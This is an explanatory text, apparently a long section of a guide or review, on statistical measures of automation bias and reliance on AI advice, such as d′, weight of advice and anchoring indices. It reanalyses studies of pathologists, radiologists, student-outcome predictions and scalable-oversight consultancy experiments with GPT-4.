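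human label: *d′* = 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.81, and *c* = −½ × (0.524 − 1.282) = 0.38

AI label: *d′* = 0.126 − (−1.645) = 1.77, and *c* = −½ × (0.126 − 1.645) = 0.76

A *d′* of 0 means people can't tell wrong lines from right ones at all. With a *d′* of about 1.8, someone who saw a wrong line and a right line side by side would pick out the wrong one about 90% of the time. A *c* of 0 puts the cut-off midway between the two averages, and a positive *c* means people are reluctant to flag lines. The AI label doubled *c* but hardly changed *d′*, so it made people less ready to flag lines without making them much worse at telling which were wrong.

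The difference in *d′* is less certain than the difference in *c*. If each group had made 353 independent judgements of wrong lines and 353 of right ones, the 95% interval would run from 0.21 to 0.55 for the difference in *c* and from −0.38 to 0.31 for the difference in *d′*. The researchers could say that readiness to flag had changed but couldn't rule out a moderate loss of sensitivity.

The sign of *c* depends on what counts as a hit. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative *c* means a tendency to accept the AI's advice, so the same two groups would score −0.38 and −0.76 by that convention. A *c* of 0 isn't always best, because in the paper's model, leaning towards acceptance improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the person.

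### What the two numbers leave open

A change in perception can also shift the criterion, as the illusion did in the line-length experiments, so a higher *c* does not prove that the label left people's hearing unchanged.

A low *d′* is also ambiguous, because the signs of a problem may be unavailable or the person may be unable to detect them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between these two cases. If traffic noise completely masks a word, even an excellent listener will have a *d′* near 0 for that line. Comparing *d′* between groups therefore makes sense only if they judged the same clips.

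The formulas also assume that impressions of wrong lines and right lines follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal spread is particularly doubtful. One reason to doubt it for transcripts is that wrong lines range from obvious nonsense to a missing "not" that is easy to miss.

Suppose impressions of wrong lines vary one and a half times as much as impressions of right ones. If people in the human-label group raised their cut-off until they flagged 5% of right lines, they would still flag 61% of wrong lines, compared with the 55% that the AI-label group flagged. On this assumption, the AI label reduced sensitivity, even though the two values of *d′* are almost equal.

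Researchers can't tell from accept-or-reject answers whether the spreads are equal, but they can if people rate each line from 1 (certainly right) to 6 (certainly wrong). They calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each of the five possible cut-offs, apply z to these rates, and plot the hits against the false alarms. If the impressions follow normal curves, the points lie roughly on a straight line, and its slope is the spread for right lines divided by the spread for wrong ones. If the slope is far from 1, researchers can measure sensitivity by the area under the curve of hit rates against false-alarm rates, which doesn't require equal spreads. Stanislaw and Todorov generally prefer this measure.

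Small numbers of errors cause another problem. A checker who flags all ten wrong lines has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 each to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the numbers of wrong and right lines. If she also flagged 2 of 40 right lines, her corrected rates are 10.5/11 and 2.5/41, and her *d′* is 3.24. If she had missed one wrong line, her *d′* would be 2.64, so a score based on so few errors is a poor measure of one person's performance.

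### Weight of advice

Some AI outputs are numbers, and then the question is how far a person moves towards them. Weight of advice measures this for someone who gives an estimate before and after seeing the AI's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the checker ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. If she first counts three speakers, then changes her answer to four after seeing that the software counted five, she gave the advice a weight of (4 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.5.

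A variant that always stays between 0 and 1 uses only the sizes of the distances:

normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The next table applies both formulas to four invented calls in which a checker and the software estimate an unknown caller's age.

| Call | First estimate | Software | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
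| 1 | 30 | 50 | 38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 52 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 45 | 44 | 48 | −3.00 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 35 | 35 | 37 | undefined | 0.50 |

On each of the first two calls, she moved 8 of the 20 years towards the software's estimate, which gives a weight of 0.4. On call 3, the software's estimate was one year below hers and she raised hers by three years, which gives a weight of −3. If she had lowered it by three years instead, the weight would have been 3. On call 4, the software's estimate matched hers, so the formula divides by zero. The average of the three defined weights is −0.73, which badly misrepresents someone who twice moved 40% of the way towards the software's estimate.

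Researchers often replace weights below 0 with 0 and weights above 1 with 1, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can distort the average. Suppose two people ignore the advice but, by chance, one person's second estimate moves halfway towards it and the other's moves the same distance away. Their weights are 0.5 and −0.5, which average 0. After the replacement, the average is 0.25, which wrongly suggests that the advice influenced them.

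The normalised weight always stays between 0 and 1 and is undefined only when all three numbers are the same. However, it doesn't show whether the checker moved toward the software's estimate or away from it. The checker scores 0.43 on call 3 for moving away, and 0.50 on call 4 for changing an estimate that already matched the software's.

Any average weight also depends on how far the advice was from people's first estimates. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports that people give advice less weight when it is very near their own estimate or very far from it. When the advice is near, many keep their first estimate. Two groups' weights are therefore comparable only if the advice was about equally far from the first estimates in both groups.

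### Weights from regression

Regression avoids the division for each call. If people average their first estimate with the advice, then

final − first = *w* × (advice − first)

and regression finds the single *w* that fits all the calls best. To calculate it, we multiply each change by the corresponding distance to the advice, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

*w* = [8 × 20 + (−8) × (−20) + 3 × (−1) + 2 × 0] / [20² + 20² + 1² + 0²] = 317 / 801 ≈ 0.40

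Call 3 now has almost no effect, because the software's estimate was so close to hers, and call 4 has none. A more flexible version gives the first estimate and the advice separate weights, which need not add up to 1:

final = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × first + *b*₂ × advice

*Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) recommends regression over the ratio formula for studies of advice, and says it also suits studies of anchoring. Regression can also test the effect of a source label directly, by letting the weight on the advice differ between labels. In a conference poster, Rebholz (2023) reports such a comparison, in which laypeople gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, but experts made no distinction.

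### High and low anchors

The anchoring index needs no first estimate. Researchers show some people a high number and others a low one, and compare the estimates that follow:

anchoring index = (average estimate after high anchor − average estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration, people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who had first considered 10%, and 45% among those who had first considered 65%. Using medians as the averages, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36.

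In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman first had a separate group answer without anchors. They set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates, so that the anchors were equally extreme for every question. They also converted the estimates people made after seeing an anchor into percentiles of the first group's estimates, which let them combine questions about different quantities.

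For the unknown caller, suppose a cold group's estimates average 40 years, with the 15th percentile at 30 and the 85th at 50. People who see a software estimate of 30 guess 37 on average, and those who see 50 guess 45. The index is (45 − 37) / (50 − 30) = 0.4. Compared with the cold group's average, the high number had more influence, moving people 5 of the 10 years towards it, while the low one moved them 3 of 10. As with any AI estimate, part of this influence may be reasonable.

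### Pathologists and an AI's cell counts

Rosbach and colleagues used both the normalised weight and regression in their study of 28 pathology specialists. Each specialist estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. In each round they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working algorithm, very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

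| Rosbach and colleagues | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Normalised weight | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Regression weight on own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Regression weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Specialists were more accurate with the AI. Across all images, the average normalised weight was 0.51, and regression gave a weight of 0.55 to the specialist's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues call this moderate anchoring, but *Context of advice* points out that whether a weight near 0.5 is too high depends on how accurate the specialist and the AI each are.

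More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. The normalised weight fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, but only two participants were on the lowest step. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence may increase reliance, but people may equally feel surer of an estimate because it agrees with the AI's.

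The weights are hard to interpret because people often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice. Suppose a specialist first estimates 30%, the AI's estimate is 40%, and she ignores it. If her second estimate drifts up to 36%, her normalised weight is 0.60, and if it drifts down to 24%, the weight is 0.27. These two weights average 0.44 even though the AI had no influence, so drift may account for a good deal of an average of 0.51.

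Regression has a similar weakness. If a specialist says 40% and the AI says 60%, the truth is probably in between, so her second estimate is likely to be above 40% whether or not she looks at the AI's. Suppose the images' true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points, and her first estimate, her second estimate and the AI's each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points. Regression would give the AI a weight of 0.42 even if she never saw its estimate. If half of the variance in her error came from mistakes she makes both times, the AI's weight would still be 0.21.

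These figures are only illustrations. The AI probably did influence the specialists, because random drift would not have made their second estimates more accurate, although practice might have. The size of that influence is much less certain than the weights suggest. The effect of the countdown is also doubtful. If haste makes first estimates less consistent, regression will shift weight from them to the AI even when nobody relies on the AI more.

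Another result has the same problem. The AI's estimate had a regression weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the specialist's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues think that participants probably recognised some of the poorer advice. But dividing the cases this way creates part of the difference by itself, because a specialist whose first estimate was badly wrong is likely to come closer to the truth on a second try, and therefore closer to an accurate AI estimate.

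### The 7% rate of automation bias

To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations, in which a correct first judgement became wrong after wrong advice. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. They found 38 negative consultations and divided them by all 560 judgements made with the AI (28 specialists times 20 images), which gives about 7%.

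This tells a hospital how often the combination of specialist and AI went wrong in this way. It doesn't tell us how susceptible the specialists were, because most of the 560 cases may have given them no opportunity for a negative consultation. For susceptibility, the calculation should be

negative-consultation rate = correct judgements that became wrong after wrong advice / cases with a correct first judgement and wrong advice

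The paper doesn't give the second number. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for five images, which makes 140 judgements, and the specialists' first estimates were correct in 100 of them. The rate would then be 38%. With 200 such cases, it would be 19%. Dividing by 560 gives 7% in both cases.

Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% figure fits the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties. But when the denominator includes all participants' cases, the percentage also depends on how often the AI was wrong and how often people were right without it, so very different levels of susceptibility could produce the same 7%.

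Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI. The round with the AI always came second, and no group repeated the task without it. A specialist could cross the threshold through ordinary inconsistency, estimating 26% one week and 24% two weeks later. If the AI was also on the wrong side, Rosbach and colleagues would count her as biased. They describe these errors as unlikely without the AI, but their design can't establish that.

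If 38% of correct judgements became wrong after wrong advice, and 10% of the same judgements became wrong when a comparison group repeated the task without AI, the AI's effect would be 28 percentage points. The existing data could also give a rough indication of how often judgements change for other reasons, because a specialist who changed from a correct judgement to a wrong one when the AI was right can't have crossed the threshold by following it. The paper counts only reversals towards the AI, but the participants' answers are public, so other researchers could count reversals away from it.

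In 29 cases, a specialist replaced a wrong judgement with a correct one after receiving correct advice from the AI. There were 38 changes in the other direction, but this doesn't show that the AI did more harm than good, because a 38 to 29 split could easily arise by chance if both kinds of change were equally likely. Nor does it show that specialists followed wrong advice more readily than correct advice. That would require knowing how many times a specialist was wrong and the AI was right. If there were only 58 such cases, for example, specialists followed the AI in half of them.

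The threshold also doesn't reflect how far off an estimate is. If the true share is 27% and a specialist moves from 45% to 24%, her error shrinks from 18 points to 3, yet this counts as a negative consultation. Most of the 38 negative consultations were probably not such near misses, since their final estimates were off by 23.6 points on average. The average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues infer that time pressure made the bias more severe. But each group had 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the gap could well be due to chance.

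### Which measure suits which task

The choice depends mainly on the form of the answer and on whether people judge before they see the AI's output.

| Task | Measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject right and wrong outputs | *d′* and *c*, alongside undercorrection and overcorrection rates | Use ratings if the spreads may be unequal |
| Write down a wording, with or without a suggestion | Difference in the share of people who end up with the suggested wrong wording | Include a cold group |
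| Give a right-or-wrong judgement before and after AI advice | Negative-consultation rate, and the matching rate for beneficial changes | Divide by the cases where each change was possible, and have a group repeat the task without AI |
| Give a number before and after AI advice | Regression weight on the advice | Have a group repeat the task without AI |
| Give a number once, after a high or low suggestion | Anchoring index | Include a cold group to separate the effects of the two suggestions |

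### Differences between people and between lines

All of these measures can mislead when researchers combine people who behave differently. Suppose two checkers both have a *d′* of 2, but one is more willing to flag lines. That checker flags 98% of wrong lines and 50% of right ones, while the other flags 50% and 2%. Their combined rates are about 74% and 26%, which give a *d′* of 1.28, even though both checkers are better than that at telling wrong lines from right ones.

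Calculating *d′* for each person and averaging the results avoids this, but brings back the problem of people with rates of 0% or 100%. It also ignores differences between lines. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) discusses the same difficulty in studies where people judge whether a speaker is lying. Some speakers seem dishonest whether or not they are telling the truth, so a result may depend on which speakers were in the videos. Similarly, in a transcript study, the noise on some clips may make any wording seem doubtful.

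Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend a mixed-effects model, which analyses every individual judgement and allows for differences between people and between items at once. For the transcript study, let *w* be +½ for a wrong line and −½ for a right one, and let *AI* be 1 under the AI label and 0 under the human label. With the invented results, the model is roughly

z(chance of flagging) = −0.38 + 1.81*w* − 0.38*AI* − 0.04(*w* × *AI*) + person + line

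The first number is the human-label group's *c* with its sign reversed, and 1.81 is its *d′*. The next two are the AI label's effects, a rise of 0.38 in *c* and a fall of 0.04 in *d′*. The "person" term lets sensitivity and criterion vary by checker, and the "line" term lets difficulty and the label's effect vary by line. Because each clip appears with both a right and a wrong line, the model can separate the effect of a clip that makes any line sound doubtful from the effect of an error that is easy to hear.

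The model also needs no correction for someone who caught all ten errors, because it estimates her sensitivity partly from everyone else's results. *The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses*, a preprint with three simulation studies, argues for mixed-effects models over separate calculations for each person. The simpler methods tend to understate uncertainty, which makes a label effect caused by a few unusual lines look more general than it is.

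The same advice applies to weights. Rosbach and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression that let specialists differ only in how high or low their estimates were overall, not in how much weight they gave the AI. It also had no term for differences between images. With only 20 images, a few unusual ones could have shifted the AI's weight of 0.44, and the reported significance test doesn't account for that.

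## Telling bias from reasonable reliance on the AI

A checker who changes her answer to match the AI's may be deferring too much, or she may have learned something from it. Weights and error rates measure how much the AI influenced her. Whether that was too much depends on how good its advice was and what she knew about it.

*Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) argues that using an AI's answer isn't a bias, even when it makes a particular decision worse, because the answer usually carries information, unlike Tversky and Kahneman's irrelevant anchors. Collins raises this objection to two experiments that *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) offered as evidence of anchoring.

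### Advice with a stated accuracy of 85%

In both experiments, online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from facts such as their absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students, and after each answer they saw the real outcome and an AI's prediction. Rastogi and colleagues wanted to induce anchoring, so they told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. In the first experiment, the AI's real accuracy on new students was 66.5%.

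The 47 participants in that experiment then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers had reversed eight correct predictions, so the AI was correct for 58.3% of these students. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. They disagreed with the other predictions only about 10% of the time, regardless of the time limit. Rastogi and colleagues treat agreement with the AI as a measure of anchoring and conclude that extra time reduces anchoring.

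Their own model of anchoring sets a stricter standard. In logarithms, it is

log odds of "pass" = α × (evidence from the record) + β × (evidence from the AI) + γ × (starting log odds)

where the evidence is the log of how much likelier the record, or the AI's prediction, would be for a student who passes than for one who fails. A rational person gives everything a weight of 1, and an anchored person has a β above 1. But people will often agree with an AI whose evidence is strong even if their β is exactly 1. Rastogi and colleagues didn't estimate β, so their agreement rates don't show whether participants gave the AI too much weight. The effect of time doesn't show it either, because someone who studies the record for longer gets more evidence from it and should disagree with wrong predictions more often.

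In the second experiment, which had 479 participants, one group worked without the AI and four groups saw its predictions, with different time limits. This AI used seven facts about each student while participants saw ten, so they had information that it lacked. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the unaided group was right 61.8% of the time. Three of the aided groups were right 36% to 38% of the time. The fourth, which had 25 seconds for these students and also learned that the AI's confidence was low, was right 43.8% of the time.

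Rastogi and colleagues conclude that anchoring harmed decisions when the AI was wrong. Wrong predictions did lead people into errors they wouldn't have made alone, but Collins points out that the same groups did better than the unaided group when the AI was right. Anyone who takes advice will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, and can avoid the harm only by ignoring the advice completely. Participants who had read that the AI was 85% accurate, and had seen this confirmed in practice, had little reason to ignore it.

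This is a good objection to the word "bias", but it doesn't show that participants relied on the AI the right amount. An experiment could address the objection by making the suggestion uninformative and telling people so. Checkers of a noisy recording might see both "We'll meet them at the station" and "We'll eat them at the station", and be told that a coin toss determines which one is shown as the proposed line. If more people choose "eat" when it is the proposed line, the whole difference is excessive reliance on the suggestion. But this wouldn't measure automation bias, because checkers would know that no machine had judged the recording.

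Researchers can also give people real advice and tell them truthfully how accurate it is, as Huang and colleagues did with the urine test. The advice should then influence people's judgments to some degree, and the researchers have to calculate how much.

### When a checker should defer

Suppose a checker answers two-choice questions, such as whether a speaker said "can" or "can't". Working alone, she is right 70% of the time, and the AI is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the AI is right and she is wrong on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of questions, and the reverse happens on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. They therefore disagree on 34% of questions, and the AI is right in 27/34, or 79%, of those.

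The table gives the results for 100 questions, along with two variations.

| Out of 100 questions | AI right 90%, independent errors | AI right 60%, independent errors | AI right 90%, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 42 | 68 |
| Only the AI right | 27 | 18 | 22 |
| Only the checker right | 7 | 28 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| AI right when they disagree | 79% | 39% | 92% |
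| Both right when they agree | 95% | 78% | 89% |

In the first column, if the checker can't tell in which disagreements the AI is wrong, her best policy is to defer every time. She then gets 90 questions right instead of 70, but she also accepts all ten of the AI's wrong answers, including seven questions she would have got right on her own. Her undercorrection rate and her negative-consultation rate are both 100%, even though deferring is her best policy.

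If the AI is right only 60% of the time, it is right in 39% of its disagreements with the checker, and deferring to it lowers her score from 70 to 60. This can happen even when the AI is very accurate overall. If a tenth of the lines in a transcript are noisy, an AI could get 60% of those and 93% of the rest right, which makes it right on 90% of all lines. A checker who knows only the overall figure will defer on the noisy lines too. Her mistake comes from having only that figure, not from giving it too much weight.

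Her accuracy also varies from question to question. If she heard "can't" clearly and is right 95% of the time when she feels this sure, an AI with 90% accuracy is right in only 32% of their disagreements. A checker who can recognise such cases should overrule the AI in them and otherwise defer to it.

The same calculation supports Collins's objection. The unaided group in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment was right 61.9% of the time. If the AI had really been 85% accurate and made independent errors, it would have been right in about 78% of its disagreements with them, so people who believed the researchers had good reason to defer to it. In fact the AI was right 60% of the time, and the unaided group disagreed with it on 37.7% of students. These figures imply that the AI was right in slightly under half of the disagreements. On average, following the AI was therefore almost as accurate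 as relying on one's own judgment, which probably explains why all the groups scored between 61% and 62% overall.

### The right amount of reliance in the wrong places

Error counts can mislead even when researchers count both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. Suppose the checker in the first column follows the AI in 24 of the 27 disagreements where the AI is right and in six of the seven where it is wrong. She gets 88 questions right. Nine of her 12 errors come from accepting wrong answers, which looks like over-reliance, but she would have gotten 90 right by accepting every answer.

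In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe this contradiction in published studies and propose a different definition. They measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI, and compare it with the share in which an ideal decision-maker with the same information would do so. They call the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely *reliance loss*, and the loss from following it in the wrong cases *discrimination loss*.

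For example, suppose the AI is right in 27 of 34 disagreements, and a checker also follows it in 27. If the 27 she follows include all seven of its errors, she is right in only 20 of the 34. All of the loss comes from poor discrimination, so telling her to trust the AI less would not address the problem.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the drop in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

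The main calculation probably exaggerates that loss, because the ideal decision-maker learns from the outcomes of the same cases it then decides, which no one could do in practice. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a more cautious version. Their method also needs the answers people gave before seeing the AI's answers, or at least answers to the same questions from people who never saw the AI's.

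### Shared evidence and unequal costs

A checker and the AI often work from the same recording, so noise from a passing lorry can mislead both. In the last column of the table, each is as accurate as in the first, but they are both wrong on eight questions instead of three. They disagree less often, and the AI is right in 92% of their disagreements, so the checker has a stronger reason to defer to it.

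Agreement, on the other hand, is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the checker and the AI tend to make the same errors. A checker who agrees with the AI can be 95% sure of the answer if their errors are independent, but only 89% sure if they share errors, which is no better than the AI's accuracy alone. If she treats the agreement as independent confirmation, she will be too confident.

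Reading the AI's line before listening can create the same problem. If the line primes her to hear "can't", her impression is partly copied from the AI's answer, and she repeats its errors. To measure how much their errors overlap without this priming, researchers need checkers to judge the same recordings without seeing the AI's lines.

The best policy also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that rejecting a line sends it to a second listener, and that a missed error does five times as much harm as a needless referral. In the first column, accepting everything does 10 × 5 = 50 units of harm. Rejecting the AI's answer whenever the checker disagrees leaves three missed errors and causes 27 needless referrals, for a total of 3 × 5 + 27 = 42 units. She should therefore reject the AI's answer whenever they disagree, even though the AI is right in 79% of those cases. This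 holds whenever a missed error does more than 27/7, or about 3.9, times as much harm as a needless referral. With the shared errors in the last column, the ratio would have to be above 11.

A checker may reject many correct lines to avoid missing a serious mistake, or accept many wrong ones to avoid costly delays. Researchers can't call either behavior biased unless they told checkers how much each kind of error counts and scored their work the same way.

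### Too little reliance

Collins thinks people more often adjust too far from good advice than too little. He reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst and others in which some participants could alter a statistical model's forecasts. Participants who could change ten of the forecasts made them less accurate, while those who could make only limited adjustments left accuracy about the same.

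He also cites an analysis by Vaccaro and others of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This is weaker support for his view, because a team can do worse when the person overrules a better AI or when she follows a worse one, and the average doesn't show which is more common.

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives much more direct evidence. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past cases. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, sometimes the patient's clinical history, sometimes both and sometimes neither. They reported their own probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

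The researchers used three designs because each has a different weakness:

- 159 radiologists read different patients under each of the four conditions, so nobody saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

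Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the reports with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel, which could be wrong.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly. The clinical history, which the AI had not used, brought their reports 4% closer to the panel's verdict.

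Gains and losses roughly cancel out in the average. The predictions improved reports when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and made them worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but worsened the reports of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

### How underweighting can coexist with harm

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated weights much like those in Rastogi and colleagues' model. In their best-fitting model, radiologists gave their own information a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26. This model also assumes the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

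Sensible discounting for evidence the radiologist and the AI share does not seem to fully explain the weight of 0.26. When the researchers measured only what the AI added to the radiologist's own information, its estimated weight was still just 0.53. That version of the model fitted the data less well and could not reproduce the harm from uncertain predictions.

Underweighting alone would not cause this harm. If a radiologist should raise her estimate from 30% to 60% but stops at 40%, she is still closer to the right answer than when she started. Her estimate gets worse only if she moves it in the wrong direction or too far, and treating shared evidence as independent can make her do either.

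Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray that makes her 60% sure of it. The AI gives a probability of 40%. That is twice the usual rate, so by itself it is evidence for the condition. If she treated it as independent evidence and gave it full weight, her estimate would rise to 80%. With the estimated weights, it would rise to only about 65%.

But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow. Suppose the AI usually gives at least 70% for such a shadow when the condition is really there. Its 40% is surprisingly low, so she should become *less* sure. She has become more sure instead, although giving the AI too little weight has made her error smaller.

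Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, radiologists who treated the AI as independent would change their reported probability in the wrong direction. In those assessments, seeing the prediction moved reports about 4 percentage points further from the panel's verdict. In another 25%, radiologists who made this mistake would still move in the right direction without overshooting, and reports came 9.5 points closer. In the remaining half, they would move in the right direction but might overshoot, and reports ended up about 3 points further away.

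The results therefore don't support simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more or less. A radiologist who gave more weight to its predictions but still treated them as independent would gain more in some cases and lose more in others. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists behaved, it would usually be better to leave a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction.

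It is also unclear whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the AI. They had read about its performance, seen 50 examples of its output and learned that it used only the X-ray. But Agarwal and colleagues don't rule out that the radiologists reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how its predictions worked. Better information might correct that mistake, but it would help people less if they can't combine two overlapping sources even when they understand both.

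### What a study must report before it calls reliance a bias

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame bias for poor decisions only if participants had enough information to work out, in principle, the best decision. They examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021, and their standard applied to 39. Researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions from all 39, but only ten of the experiments met the standard in at least one condition. Some researchers told participants the AI had one accuracy rate and then showed them an AI with a different one, as Rastogi and colleagues did.

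A study of checkers should report at least the following:

- what checkers knew about the AI's accuracy on the kind of item they judged, and whether that was true of the items in the study
- how accurate similar people are on the same items without the AI, and how often the AI is right when they disagree with it
- how often the AI and unaided people make the same errors
- what a missed error and a false alarm cost, whether checkers knew this, and whether the researchers scored them by the same costs
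- how often checkers accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones
- the best score that someone could reach with the information checkers had, and the deference baseline, which is the accuracy of always accepting the AI's answer

The best score is the hardest to calculate because it depends on what each checker could hear or see in each item. Agarwal and colleagues had to estimate it with a statistical model, and other researchers could reasonably choose a different one. Readers can judge how much the conclusion depends on that choice if researchers report their assumptions and whether other plausible ones lead to the same conclusion.

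A randomised study without this information can still show that seeing the AI's answer changed people's decisions, and whether those decisions became more or less accurate. But as Hullman and colleagues note, it can't show that people used the AI badly.

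## Measuring the bias when the checker knows less than the AI

Estimating how well a checker could have done is hardest when she doesn't know the subject. Suppose a doctor dictates "start hydroxyzine 25 mg" and the software writes "start hydralazine 25 mg". A transcriber without medical training looks up hydralazine and finds that it is a real drug, sold in 25 mg tablets. This makes her surer of the line, though she would have found the same about hydroxyzine. Because hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine relieves itching, it would be more useful to check what the patient complained of, but she may not know enough to think of that.

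Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight and look for methods that let people judge the outputs of systems that know more than they do. In debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

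Researchers usually compare these methods with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and a person decides whether to believe it. They normally assign the answer and make it wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for its own answer. This is closer to ordinary use, where, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person often has to decide whether to accept a single model's answer.

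Someone who accepts everything scores 50% in ordinary consultancy, but in open consultancy she scores whatever the AI scores. These scores are the deference baselines for the two versions.

### Forty-eight questions, three ratings each

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested open consultancy on 106 freelancers in the UK. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The only difference was that one sentence used a word for weeping and the other used a word for crying out.

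For each question, people first rated how probable each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer, with its reasoning, and rated the probabilities again. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a third rating. Half of them, chosen at random, also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

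GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so a person who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%. After about 16 hours of research each, people without the guidance averaged 74% and people with it averaged 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 67 people in the first of two waves, the guidance group did significantly worse. That gap disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers revised the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

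Experts who reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Asking an AI what to check in its own answer may not help much if it overlooks the same things it missed when answering.

An average of 74% is about half a question below GPT-4's score. People could have reached it by correcting one of GPT-4's errors and rejecting one or two of its right answers, or by correcting six and rejecting six or seven. The narrow spread of scores suggests the first. In the group without guidance, the standard deviation was four percentage points, or about two questions. It would have been about six points if each person had independently had a 74% chance of getting each question right. Scores cluster this closely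 when most people give the same answers, as they would if they mostly accepted GPT-4's.

### Research that raises confidence in a wrong answer

The three ratings show that research raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answer, even on questions where GPT-4 was wrong. The odds they gave its answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. The guidance didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who had it moved just as far towards wrong answers as those who didn't, but less far towards right ones.

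Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, much as the transcriber did when she found that hydralazine was a real drug. Some of the participants' written reasons fit this. One participant, who had accepted a wrong medical answer, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Deference better explains the reason given by another participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was usually right.

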